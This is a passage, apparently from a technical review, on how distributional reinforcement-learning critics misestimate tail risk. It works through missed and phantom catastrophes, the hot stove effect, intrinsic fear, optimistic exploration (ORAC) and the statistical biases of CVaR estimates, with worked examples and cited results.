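In a test on a simulated boat that had to avoid ten obstacles among eight vortices, the ordinary IQN agent collided in 21.9% of episodes and an agent with a variant of the correction collided in 16.5%. When the agents also focused more on the worse outcomes when near obstacles, the figures were 15.4% and 14.2%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The corrected agent reached its goal much more often (83% against 65%), but most of that gap came from episodes in which the ordinary agent ran out of time, probably in one of its five training runs. The experiment did not compare predicted with real distributions, so it is unclear whether the correction made the tails more accurate.

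Both kinds of error can occur on the same task. *Value Flows* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared critics' predictions with 5,000 recorded attempts at a task that involves closing a window and a drawer. C51 predicted a noisy distribution with many peaks, while the distribution from CODAC, a quantile method for learning from logs, collapsed to a single peak. The paper's own critic, which generates returns by gradually transforming random noise, had about a third of the error of the better of these two.

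### Disasters that fall between the quantiles

A critic that gives each of its $M$ values the same probability can only represent probabilities that are multiples of $1/M$. Haußmann and Kandemir prove that such a critic must either leave out an event with a probability $p$ below $1/(2M)$ or give it more than twice its true probability. A critic with 51 values must either leave out the risky action's disaster, as in the first section, or give it a probability of at least 1/51. That is almost four times the true 0.005 and makes the tail cost at least 39 instead of 10. The same holds for the milder action, which is within the budget, so the critic can accept that action only by leaving out its disaster.

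They also trained critics on a chain in which an action leads to a disaster two steps later with probability $p = 0.005$. Critics with 128 equally weighted values mostly missed the disaster, and their estimates of its probability were off by a factor of more than 100. They estimate that such critics need about $10/p$ values, or 2,000 here, to locate it. Their alternative learns a smooth density and draws 100,000 samples from it, which brought the estimated probability to within about 17% of the true value. But it made a rare cluster of outcomes far from the rest much too wide, and it fails when outcomes are exact values such as 0 or 100, as in the running example.

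Using more quantiles has a cost of its own, because the outermost ones are hard to learn. If a cost has density $f$ at its τ-quantile, the standard error of that quantile, estimated from $n$ independent samples, is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)/n}}{f}.$$

The probability density $f$ is small in the tail, so a slight error in probability becomes a large error in cost. With 1,000 samples of an exponentially distributed cost that averages 10, the standard error of the estimated quantile is 0.3 at the median and 3.1 at the 0.99-quantile.

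In reinforcement learning the quantiles also depend on one another through the targets. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Peng and Zhang, 2026) shows that with $m$ quantiles and $n$ samples per action, the error of the worst quantile is at most of the order of $\sqrt{m/n}$. *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) shows that adding quantiles does not make the worst one less accurate if the density of the one-step rewards stays above some minimum everywhere. If the density fades to zero at the ends of its range, the worst quantile can become less accurate as $m$ grows, and in one constructed example its variance grows almost in proportion to $m$. The root-mean-square error over all quantiles does not grow with $m$ in either case. A tail cost averages several quantiles, so it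 should be more stable than the highest quantile alone.

These results describe a best case. They assume a fixed policy, a finite number of states, equal amounts of data for every action and rewards with a smooth density. The last assumption rules out a cost that is either 0 or 100. The results also measure the distance to the distribution that the critic would learn from unlimited data, and that distribution can itself be wrong, as in the example of the ship stuck in the channel.

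## Do errors correct themselves as the agent gathers experience?

An agent that learns from its own actions tends to correct its underestimates of cost but not its overestimates. If it underestimates the cost of a dangerous action, it keeps taking the action until a disaster raises the estimate, provided the agent survives. If it believes a harmless action is dangerous, it stops taking the action and collects no data that could lower the estimate. False risks in learned distributions can therefore last as long as the agent acts on them.

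Suppose an agent repeats an action, recomputes the plug-in tail cost after every trial, and permanently abandons the action the first time the estimate exceeds the budget of 5. After $n$ trials with $k$ disasters, the estimate is $100k/(0.05n) = 2000k/n$, capped at 100. A single disaster before the 400th trial therefore makes the agent abandon the action.

This rule works for the risky action, whose true tail cost is 10. The agent is certain to give it up eventually, and does so after the first disaster 86% of the time. The milder action has a disaster once in 500 trials and a true tail cost of 4, which is within the budget. But 55% of the time its first disaster comes before the 400th trial, early enough to make the agent give it up. Including later disasters, the agent eventually gives it up 80% of the time. If the agent kept going, its estimate would settle at 4 and would be above the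 budget after 10,000 trials in only about 11% of cases, so most of these phantom catastrophes are due to stopping.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March named this pattern the hot stove effect in 2001. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. Early theory assumed that a learner stops trying actions it dislikes, but *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that trying them less often is enough to produce the effect. It is therefore relevant to agents that act partly at random and so never give up an action completely.

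Denrell's example uses payoffs, so low values are bad. An option's payoffs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average is positive or once more if it is negative. The learner's final estimate is the average of all its payoffs. Across learners, the mean estimate is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative one. In terms of cost, most learners overestimate the option's cost, even though each simply averages the payoffs it received.

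Later data dilutes a good first impression more than a bad one, because learners take more trials after a good one. If the first two payoffs average +1, they add up to 2, and after ten more trials the expected average is 2/12, or 0.17. If they average −1, one more trial leaves the expected average at −2/3. As a result, about 18% of all learners go from a good first impression to a bad final one, and only about 10% go the other way.

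With $k$ trials at first, $h$ more after a good start and $l$ more after a bad one, the average error is

$$-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. The error is proportional to σ, so options with more variable outcomes look worse. If the learner quits after a bad start ($l = 0$), the error grows from −0.141 to −0.235 and the share of pessimists rises to 68%.

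The result doesn't depend on the bell curve. Let $\bar C$ be the average cost of the first $k$ trials, $n(\bar C)$ the number of further trials, and μ the true average cost. The final average then has the expected value

$$\mu + k\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\bar C,\ \frac{1}{k+n(\bar C)}\right).$$

If a higher first average leads to fewer further trials, the fraction rises with $\bar C$, so the covariance is positive and the learner overestimates the cost on average. Denrell proves the same result for a learner that moves its estimate a fixed part of the way towards each new outcome, similar to how a critic learns. The bias fades with enough further trials, but the learner is slow to retry options it estimates to be costly.

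A Bayesian learner starts with correct beliefs about how good options generally are and gives small samples less weight. Denrell finds that such learners are unbiased on average, however they choose their sample sizes. If a rational learner expected new data to move its belief in a particular direction, it would already have moved its belief that way. Yet most of them end up pessimistic. When the options' true averages are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and each option's payoffs vary around its average with the same variance, 53.4% of learners believe that their option is worse than average, although only half of the options are. With a payoff variance of 5, the share is 57.7%. The pessimists have little data and therefore mild beliefs, so a smaller number of optimists with more data and stronger beliefs balance them in the average.

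Denrell's proof that most learners are pessimistic covers only symmetric distributions, and the costs of rare disasters are far from symmetric. Suppose learners try the risky action twice, then ten more times if they saw no disaster and once more if they did. Their estimates of the mean cost average 0.75, above the true value of 0.5, as the theorem predicts. But nearly all of them underestimate the cost, because 94% see no disaster and estimate 0. The rest estimate 8 or more.

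### People learning from small samples

People show the same neglect of rare events in experiments. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read the odds. The other half saw two buttons, each of which drew an outcome from one gamble, and could press them as often as they liked before choosing one gamble for real money.

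People chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of the 25 who learned about the options by pressing buttons. Twelve of those 25 had drawn the large loss less often than its odds implied, and all twelve gambled, as did six of the other thirteen.

The students drew a median of 15 times per pair of gambles, or about seven times per gamble. In small samples, people are more likely to see a rare event less often than expected than more often. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% event, about 392 see it fewer than two times, 285 see it exactly twice, and 323 see it more than twice. In the experiment, 78% of the students saw the rare event less often than expected.

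Recent draws also mattered more than early ones. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. Giving more weight to recent draws further reduces the influence of rare events, because a rare event is unlikely to be among them.

Researchers disagree about how much of the underweighting of rare events comes from unlucky samples. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that sampling error explains it, while Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that it goes beyond sampling error. More experience corrects errors from unlucky samples, but not a habit of giving old events too little weight.

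These findings are compatible with the hot stove effect. The button presses were free, so a bad draw gave the students no reason to stop drawing. More importantly, an agent's early errors about a rare disaster are mostly underestimates, and lasting overestimates accumulate as disasters strike. After 100 trials of the milder action, 82% of agents have seen no disaster and estimate a cost of 0, while 18% have given up the action. The share that has given it up rises to 55% by the 400th trial and to 80% in the long run.

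### Agents that forget disasters

An agent that uses a neural network can learn to avoid a danger and then forget it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) explains that disasters make up a shrinking share of the training data once the policy avoids them. The network's estimates for those states then drift, and nothing stops the policy from returning to them. A larger penalty for disasters doesn't help, because the penalty disappears from the data along with the disasters. An agent that stores a separate value for every state in a table would not have this problem.

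The game Adventure Seeker was designed to show that an agent can return to catastrophic errors after learning to avoid them. The player stands on a hill, at a position between 0 and 1, and moves left or right by 0.01 each turn, plus random noise. The reward is the player's height, which increases to the right, but a player who goes past either edge falls off and the game ends. The solution is to climb and turn back before the edge. A deep Q-network (DQN), the neural version of Q-learning, learned this quickly, but with further training it began always moving right and fell off again. In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a DQN eventually failed at a constant rate.

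Intrinsic fear, a proposed remedy, adds a second network that predicts the probability of a disaster within the next few steps. After each disaster, the method stores the preceding states in a danger buffer that it never empties. The second network trains on equal numbers of states from this buffer and from a buffer of safe states. The agent subtracts the predicted probability, multiplied by a constant called the fear factor, from its training targets.

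In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Cart-Pole results depended on how many steps before a disaster counted as dangerous. When only a few did, some agents survived for millions of steps and others failed often. In the bad runs, the fear network gave a warning only in the last five moves, when it was too late to recover. Lipton and colleagues therefore used 20 steps. They also tried replaying disasters more often in training, but the resulting agents did no better than an ordinary DQN.

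The method was less consistent on three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a disaster. In Asteroids, intrinsic fear raised the score and reduced the number of lost lives. In Seaquest, it raised the score but left the rate of lost lives about the same.

A permanent memory of disasters can also make an agent too cautious. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, intrinsic fear reduces the average reward per step by at most the fear factor times the share of time the best policy spends in the danger zone. If that share is 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 with the fear factor of 0.5 used for Atari, but could be up to 0.4 with the factor of 40 used in Adventure Seeker. The guarantee is therefore weak at high fear factors unless the best policy almost never enters the danger zone. The fear network also trains on a balanced mix of dangerous and safe states, which inflates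 predicted risks unless one corrects for it.

Gao and colleagues' method also adds a cost near remembered dangers. It keeps the memory relevant by storing only the unsafe states that the previous policy visited. But a policy that has learned to avoid a danger adds no new examples of it, so the memory could run out while the agent still needs it.

Forgetting weakens the asymmetry between the two errors. An agent can forget a phantom catastrophe as easily as a real one and then try the action again. However, the estimate for an avoided action can drift up as well as down, so forgetting does not reliably correct it.

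Correction can also fail for actions that the agent keeps taking. In ordinary prediction, collecting data where a model is wrong gives it the right answers. But a critic's training target includes its own prediction for the next state, so new experience can reinforce an old error. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, show that Q-learning does not always correct its errors when trained on its own experience, and that results can be poor when rewards are noisy, sparse or delayed. The cost of a rare disaster several steps away is both sparse and delayed, so an agent may need to experience several disasters before its cost estimate for the action that led to them is high enough.

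### Overestimates that stay put

Overestimates spread little because, as Gao and colleagues point out, the policy avoids the overestimated actions. But this also prevents the agent from correcting them. Suppose a safe action has an estimated cost of 20 and another action in the same state has a correct estimate of 4. The agent takes the second action, so the estimates for earlier states are updated using the 4, and the false 20 spreads no further. The agent also never observes that the first action costs nothing, so the estimate for that action stays near 20.

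An overestimate can still spread backward when the agent has only one way forward, because the previous state's estimate has no lower value to update toward. If the false estimate is 20 and the discount factor is 0.99, the estimate ten steps earlier is still about 18. The error stops spreading only at a junction where the agent can go another way, and the agent then avoids the whole route that leads to the false estimate.

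The usual measurements of bias mostly miss false alarms about actions the agent refuses, because the test episodes that Gao and colleagues and Li and colleagues used contain only actions the agent takes. A critic could therefore show no bias and still have many such false alarms, so these measurements are much better at detecting underestimates.

Agents that learn only from a log cannot correct an overestimate through their own experience. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) describes a method for such agents that deliberately raises the estimated cost of unsafe actions, and of actions missing from the log, above a threshold. The justification is the same as Gao and colleagues', that the policy avoids high-cost actions anyway. If a harmless action is missing from the log, the agent will keep avoiding it until someone collects new data.

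### An agent that took neither route

An uncorrected overestimate probably explains why the risk-averse agent in McCarthy and colleagues' maze could get stuck taking neither route. The agent loses 1 reward per step for up to 32 steps and gets 16 for reaching the goal, so staying away from the goal lowers its reward. But doing so also avoids the costs on both routes, so the safety constraint gives the agent no reason to move. If it believes that the long route's cost exceeds the budget of 5, it is unlikely to find out otherwise.

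McCarthy and colleagues respond with ORAC, which keeps a separate exploration policy and is optimistic only while it collects data.

1. It trains several cost critics. For each quantile, it takes the average of their predictions minus a multiple of their standard deviation, and computes an optimistic tail cost from the results.
2. It computes an optimistic reward in the same way from two reward critics, but adds the standard deviation instead of subtracting it.
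3. It moves the agent's usual action a limited distance in the direction that increases the optimistic reward minus a weight $\bar\lambda$ times the optimistic tail cost $\hat Q_C$.

The weight depends on the budget $d$ and on the penalty weight λ that the agent learns in training:

$$\bar\lambda = \max\big(\lambda - (d - \hat Q_C),\ 0\big).$$

With λ = 3 and a budget of 5, an optimistic tail cost of 4 gives a weight of 2, and an optimistic tail cost of 7 gives a weight of 5. The agent therefore pursues reward more boldly where the optimistic estimate is within the budget.

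The policy that the agent will eventually use still learns from the ordinary tail cost. If the exploration policy tries a route that is too dangerous, the new data should raise the estimate. Wu and colleagues add the critics' disagreement to the cost to make the agent cautious, whereas ORAC subtracts it to decide what to try. ORAC's approach comes from *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (2019), which deals only with reward. The paper describes "pessimistic underexploration", in which an agent keeps acting near a false peak in its cautious reward estimate, and argues that trying actions away from the peak quickly corrects the critic.

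In the maze, ORAC found the long route in all ten runs when the guard probability was 0.15 and in eight of ten when it was 0.10, compared with six and three for the ordinary risk-averse agent. ORAC also learned faster, averaging 230,000 and 263,000 steps instead of 308,000 and 425,000 (counting each failure as 500,000).

The other tasks showed smaller differences. PointGoal1 and PointButton1 are simulated navigation tasks with hazards. In CityLearn, the agent manages a building's energy use and must keep the building comfortable through random power cuts. The table compares the two methods over ten training runs each.

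| Task and budget | Tail fraction α | Reward, ordinary | Reward, ORAC | Tail cost, ordinary | Tail cost, ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 10 | 0.5 | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| PointGoal1, 10 | 0.25 | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1, 10 | 0.5 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1, 10 | 0.25 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| CityLearn, 720 | 0.05 | −1,418 | −1,299 | 700 | 703 |

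Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. The clearest gain is in CityLearn, where ORAC lost about 8% less reward and both methods stayed within the budget. Power cuts there don't depend on what the agent does, so it will learn about them regardless, but it can still fail to try better ways to prepare, such as storing more energy in the battery.

The experiments do not show that correcting overestimated costs caused the improvement, because ORAC is optimistic about reward as well as cost, and McCarthy and colleagues did not test either kind of optimism alone. They varied the amount of cost optimism on PointButton1 at α = 0.5. Subtracting half a standard deviation gave a tail cost of 14.3, worse than the ordinary agent's 11.9, while subtracting one gave 9.6 and subtracting one and a half gave 10.3. Two of these settings had only four runs each, so the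 pattern may be chance.

Optimistic exploration also means taking actions that the agent estimates are too dangerous, and some of those estimates will be correct. McCarthy and colleagues aim only for a policy that is safe after training, and they do not guarantee that ORAC stays within the budget while it learns.

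## Does tail weighting amplify one error more than the other?

Tail weighting enlarges phantom and missed catastrophes by about the same factor, at most 1/α. The difference between them comes from random error in the estimate. Random errors in the outcomes' estimated probabilities lower the estimated tail cost on average, while random errors in their estimated costs raise it. An agent that picks the option with the lowest estimate adds a further downward bias.

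### The factor of 1/α

The table shows the true tail cost of the risky action, which ends in a disaster costing 100 once in 200 tries, and the plug-in estimates from 100 records. The last column gives the estimate for the safe action, which always costs 0, when a faulty sensor has recorded one disaster that never happened. At α = 1 the tail cost is the ordinary average.

| α | True tail cost, risky action | Risky action, no disaster logged | Risky action, one disaster logged | Safe action, one false disaster logged |
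|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Going from the average to the worst 5% multiplies both errors by 20. A log without a disaster puts the risky action 10 too low instead of 0.5, and a false disaster puts the safe action 20 too high instead of 1. If disasters make up a share $p$ of outcomes, the tail cost is

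$$100 \times \min(p/\alpha,\ 1),$$

so the growth stops once disasters fill the whole tail. The false disaster, at one record in 100, reaches this ceiling at α = 0.01. The missed disaster reaches it only at α = 0.005, so between these two values only the underestimate keeps growing. At α = 0.005 a learner that logged one disaster gets the risky action exactly right, although it believes disasters are twice as common as they are.

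The same factor limits the error for any distribution. Let $P$ be the true distribution of the cost return and $Q$ the learned one. The tail cost averages the quantiles above 1−α, so

$$|\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(P)-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Q)| \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^1 |F_P^{-1}(u)-F_Q^{-1}(u)|\,du.$$

The integral is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average gap between the quantiles of the two distributions. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use this bound in *Beyond Expected Values* to analyse a planner that searches a tree of possible futures. For the false disaster the distance is 1, and the error of 20 is the largest the bound allows at α = 0.05.

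The bound is too pessimistic if the error is spread over many quantiles. When the root-mean-square error across all quantiles is $e$, the tail cost can be off by at most $e/\sqrt{\alpha}$, which is about 4.5 times $e$ at α = 0.05. Cheng and Zhang showed that in their idealised setting the root-mean-square error does not grow with the number of quantiles, so this limit does not grow either.

Random sampling error also tends to grow more slowly than 1/α. Bartl and Eckstein (2024), in *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk*, give the variance of the plug-in estimate as 1/α² times a quantity that itself shrinks with the tail. For an exponentially distributed cost with an average of 10, the standard error with $n$ samples is approximately

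$$10\sqrt{\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha n}}.$$

At α = 0.05 this is about 6 times the standard error of the average, and at α = 0.01 about 14 times. The full factor applies to the risky action, because lowering α removes only harmless outcomes from the tail and the same few disasters still determine the estimate. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* that when costs can be extremely large, no learning method avoids the factor 1/α in the worst case.

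Larger errors change more decisions only if the budget stays fixed. With a budget of 5, an agent that judges actions by average cost accepts the risky action, which is correct by its own criterion, and one false disaster in 100 records does not make it refuse the safe action. At α = 0.05, either a false disaster or a missed one changes the decision. A single disaster puts the estimate over budget if the log has fewer than 20/α records, and an action exactly at the budget has a disaster once in 20/α tries on average. The value of 20/α is 400 at α = 0.05 and 2,000 at α = 0.01, so the data needed to avoid either error grows as α shrinks.

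Suppose instead that the designer scales the budget, using 0.25 for the average and 5 for the worst 5%. The agent then makes the same decision under either measure about every action whose only cost is a rare disaster of 100, because the cost and the budget are both 20 times larger for the tail. Which actions count as dangerous also depends on α. The milder action, which causes a disaster once in 500 tries, has a true tail cost of 4 at α = 0.05 and 20 at α = 0.01. With a budget of 5, refusing it is a phantom catastrophe at α = 0.05 but correct at α = 0.01.

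### Errors about probabilities push the estimate down

The tail cost is the minimum over all numbers $x$ of

$$x + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(Z-x,\,0)]}{\alpha}.$$

For any fixed $x$ this is an ordinary average, which a random sample estimates without bias. But the plug-in estimate uses the $x$ that gives the lowest value on the sample. As with minimisation bias, the average of the minimum is at most the minimum of the average, so the estimate is too low on average or, at best, unbiased.

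In mathematical terms, the tail cost is concave in the probability distribution. Tselishchev (2019) proves in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall* that the tail cost of a mixture of distributions is at least the average of their separate tail costs. Mixing the distributions from all possible logs of 100 trials, weighted by their probabilities, gives the true distribution, so their average tail cost is no more than the true one.

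At α = 0.05 this effect is negligible for the risky action, because a log of 100 trials almost never contains enough disasters to reach the ceiling. At α = 0.01 one disaster is enough, so the estimate is 100 in the 39% of logs with a disaster and 0 in the rest. The average estimate is 39, while the true value is 50. At α = 0.005 the average is still 39, but the true value is 100.

If a cost follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its true tail cost at α = 0.05 is 2.06. With 20 samples, the estimate is the single highest sample, which averages 1.87 and falls below the true value about two thirds of the time. At α = 0.01, the estimate is still the highest of the 20 samples, but the true value is 2.67. With 100 samples and α = 0.05, the estimate is only about 0.05 too low on average. This bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the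 sample size, faster than the random error, so it matters mainly when few samples reach the tail.

Pitera and Schmidt measured a consequence of this in simulated financial data. They used 250 normally distributed daily returns to estimate the loss that should be exceeded on 1% of days. Later losses exceeded the estimate from the raw sample on about 1.35% of days. In another test, with a heavier-tailed distribution, 50 observations and a 5% target, losses exceeded the estimate from a fitted curve about 6% of the time and the estimate from the raw sample nearly 7% of the time. Part of the excess comes from random error, because an estimate that is too low adds more exceedances than an estimate too high by the same amount removes. They found a similar bias in estimates of the tail cost.

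Other tail measures behave the same way. The entropic risk measure, which gives extreme costs exponentially more weight, is

$$\frac{1}{a}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{aZ}],$$

where a larger $a$ means more aversion to risk. The logarithm bends downward, so the estimate from a sample is too low on average. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, simulated an insurer that sets its premium from 50 to 500 past losses, repeating each setting 10,000 times. The more risk-averse the insurer, the more it underestimated the risk, and the underestimate was still significant with 500 losses.

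Some samples can still produce very large overestimates. Bartl and Eckstein drew a million samples of 3,250 costs each from a distribution with a very heavy tail and estimated the tail cost at α = 0.1. In some samples, the plug-in estimate was off by more than 1,000%. They also note that estimates from small blocks of data are skewed to the right, so the median estimate is often too low. An agent with one log is therefore more likely to miss a danger than to exaggerate it.

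The argument applies to estimates that use the raw sample, but fitting a curve can reverse the bias. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, explain that an extreme tail contains too few observations for a plain average to be stable, so statisticians often fit a curve to a larger part of the data and extend it into the tail. *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* (2014) finds that for heavy-tailed losses such an estimate is usually too high on average, because extreme quantiles rise at an increasing rate as the fitted parameters increase.

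For example, suppose the cost exceeded once in 1,000 tries is $1000^{\xi}$, where ξ describes how heavy the tail is. If the true ξ is 0.5, this cost is 31.6. A learner that is equally likely to fit 0.4 or 0.6 estimates the cost as 15.8 or 63.1, an average of 39.5, which is 25% too high.

### Errors about costs push the estimate up

Suppose an action leads to one of 20 equally likely states, each of which always costs 4, and the critic's estimate for each state has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. If an agent averages the 20 estimates, the result is about 4 and almost never exceeds the budget of 5. At α = 0.05, the agent uses only the highest of the 20 estimates, which averages 5.87, so it refuses the action 97% of the time. If every state truly cost 6, this agent would practically never accept the action.

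This is the reverse of minimisation bias, because the agent takes the lowest estimate among its actions but the highest among the states that could follow. The effect recurs in any method that applies the tail cost at every step. Trinh and colleagues' planner does this, so noise in its estimates for later states could push up the estimates for earlier ones.

The general argument uses the same formula as before. The function $\max(z-x,0)$ is flat up to $x$ and then rises, so zero-mean noise in $z$ can raise its average but never lower it:

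$$\mathbb{E}[\max(Z+N-x,\,0)] \ge \mathbb{E}[\max(Z-x,\,0)].$$

Here $N$ is noise that averages zero whatever the value of $Z$. The inequality holds for every $x$, so it also holds for the minimum over $x$, and the tail cost of $Z+N$ is at least that of $Z$. *Systemic Risk* (2019) describes the same property for a broad class of risk measures that includes the tail cost.

When a distributional critic treats the noise $N$ as part of the spread of the cost $Z$, it estimates the tail cost of $Z+N$. If the cost follows a standard normal distribution and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, the total standard deviation is 1.12 and the tail cost at α = 0.05 rises from 2.06 to 2.31. If the outcome has no risk and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the estimated tail cost is 2.06 too high, even though the predicted average is correct.

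An agent that judges actions by their average would not notice this noise, so tail weighting creates the error instead of enlarging it. At α = 0.05, an action that always costs 4 goes over the budget of 5 once the false spread has a standard deviation above 0.48. Lowering α makes the problem worse, but slowly. For normally distributed noise the false tail cost is 2.06, 2.67 and 2.89 standard deviations at α = 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005. If the noise consists of rare large jumps instead, it can reach

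$$\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

standard deviations, or 4.4, 10 and 14.

Tselishchev's theorem also explains why a critic that learns from its own changing predictions overestimates risk. The critic pools its shifting training targets into one distribution, and the tail cost of that distribution is at least the average of the targets' separate tail costs.

Pooling two situations is correct if the agent can't tell them apart, because it then faces the risk of both. Prasad checked whether this kind of hidden information explained the false risk trade-offs in the arcade games by examining the strongest predictions in states where the agent's observation largely determined the distribution of outcomes. The audit refuted 80% of these predictions in Breakout and 91% in Asterix, with a wide margin of error for Asterix (62% to 98%). The rates for all of the strongest predictions were 84% and 66% respectively,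 so hidden information does not seem to explain the false spread.

A critic can also learn too narrow a spread, as happens with the smoothed quantile loss, and tail weighting then enlarges the resulting underestimate. Tail weighting raises the estimate when the critic adds noise to its predictions, but not when it averages away real risk.

### Choosing the lowest estimate pushes it down again

Tail weighting makes minimisation bias stronger because each estimate uses fewer samples. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015) point out in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* that the estimate effectively averages only $\alpha N$ of $N$ samples.

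Suppose an agent chooses among ten actions whose costs all follow the standard normal distribution, using 20 samples of each. At α = 0.05, a single estimate of tail cost averages 1.87, but the lowest of the ten averages 1.14, which is 0.93 below the true value. If the agent compared mean costs instead, its estimate for the chosen action would be only 0.34 too low on average. With 1,000 samples per action, these errors shrink to about 0.05 for mean cost and 0.12 for tail cost at α = 0.05, while the error at α = 0.01 is about 0.22.

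The agent underestimates cost when the variation among the 20 numbers is real, but the same arithmetic makes it overestimate when the variation is noise. If each of the ten actions leads to 20 states that all cost 4 with certainty, and the estimates have unit noise, the agent again takes the lowest of ten maxima. The result averages 5.14, which is 1.14 too high, and in 73% of cases all ten actions appear to be over the budget of 5.

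In finance, the problem appears when an investor chooses the mix of assets with the lowest estimated tail cost. *Minimizing Shortfall* (2011) notes that estimation error matters more for the tail cost than for volatility, because most of the data are used only to identify the largest losses. In *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015) calculated the error for large portfolios with normally distributed returns and checked the results by simulation. They found that keeping the error acceptable would take an unrealistic amount of data for any reasonable number of assets. If one asset happens to beat another on every day in the sample, buying the first and selling the second appears to make unlimited profit without risk, which they call a "mirage of arbitrage".

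Their results also limit the claim that a smaller α makes the bias worse. Raising α includes more of the data in the average, but it hardly reduced the amount of data needed for a relative error of about 5%. It also made the mirage more likely, because gains then outweighed losses in the average more often. An agent that chooses one action at a time cannot combine actions in this way, so the mirage does not carry over to it.

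Sadana and colleagues describe choosing the lowest estimate as a source of optimism beyond the underestimate built into the risk measure. The choice can also be unstable. Mulumudi and colleagues construct a case with two options and very heavy-tailed costs in which a single observation can change which option has the lower estimated tail cost. The probability of this falls only slowly as the amount of data grows.

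### Base rates and the number of errors

How often each error occurs also depends on how many actions are dangerous. Suppose an agent has 100 records for each of 1,000 actions. Ten of the actions are as dangerous as the risky action, and the rest are harmless. With a budget of 5 and α = 0.05, the agent refuses any action with a logged disaster. Each dangerous action has a 61% chance of having no disaster in its log, so the agent misses about 6 of the 10.

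If 1% of harmless actions have a false disaster in their log, the agent also refuses about 10 of the 990 harmless actions, so only about 4 of its 14 refusals are correct. Phantoms outnumber misses, even though the agent misjudges 61% of dangerous actions and only 1% of harmless ones, because there are far more harmless actions.

If 1% of logs contain a false disaster, about one record in 10,000 is false. At one false record in 1,000 there would be 94 phantoms, and at one in 100,000 there would be only one. Phantom and missed catastrophes are equally common at about one false record in 16,000. If half of the 1,000 actions were dangerous and one record in 10,000 were false, the agent would miss about 300 dangerous actions and refuse only 5 harmless ones.

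Phantoms can also be common without any false records. If the 990 other actions were like the milder action, whose true tail cost is 4, about 180 of them would have a real disaster in their log, and the agent would refuse those 180.

These counts are the same at α = 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005 for the dangerous and harmless actions, because one disaster in 100 records is enough to cause a refusal at all three values. At α = 1 both errors disappear, because the dangerous action's average cost is within the budget and one recorded disaster does not push the estimated average over it. In this example, tail weighting makes both errors possible, and the base rates determine which is more common.

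### Which effect wins

Sampling bias and critic noise can offset each other. Suppose costs have a true standard deviation of 1 and the critic adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. At α = 0.05, the estimate for a single action from 20 samples averages 2.09, close to the true 2.06, because the sampling bias nearly cancels the effect of the added spread. With more samples, the sampling bias shrinks and the estimate rises towards 2.31.

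If the agent picks the lowest of ten such estimates, the chosen one stays too low until there are roughly 300 samples per action. At α = 0.01, the estimate stays too low until about 70 samples for a single action and roughly 600 per action for the lowest of ten. A smaller α therefore keeps estimates too low up to a larger sample size, but they eventually become too high if more data do not remove the false spread.

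| Source of error | Direction | Growth as α shrinks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster missing from the log | Down | 1/α, up to the ceiling | Derived |
| False disaster in the log | Up | 1/α, up to the ceiling | Derived |
| Sampling error in probabilities | Down on average | Grows, but fades with more samples | Derived, and measured in simulated financial data |
| Noise mistaken for spread | Up | Slow for normal noise, faster for rare jumps | Derived; false spread measured in games and simulated robots, but not its effect at different α |
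| Choosing the lowest estimate | Down | Usually slower than 1/α | Derived, and measured for portfolios |

Missed catastrophes should dominate when disasters are rare in the data, the agent has many actions to choose from, and its estimates closely follow the recorded outcomes. Phantom catastrophes should dominate when most actions are harmless, data are plentiful, and the critic learns a false spread from its own predictions. The same agent can meet both sets of conditions in different states.

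There is too little evidence on learned critics to test this prediction. Prasad compared two tail fractions in Seaquest but measured only how often the critic identified the safer action, not whether either action would exceed a budget.

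## Which error does more damage?

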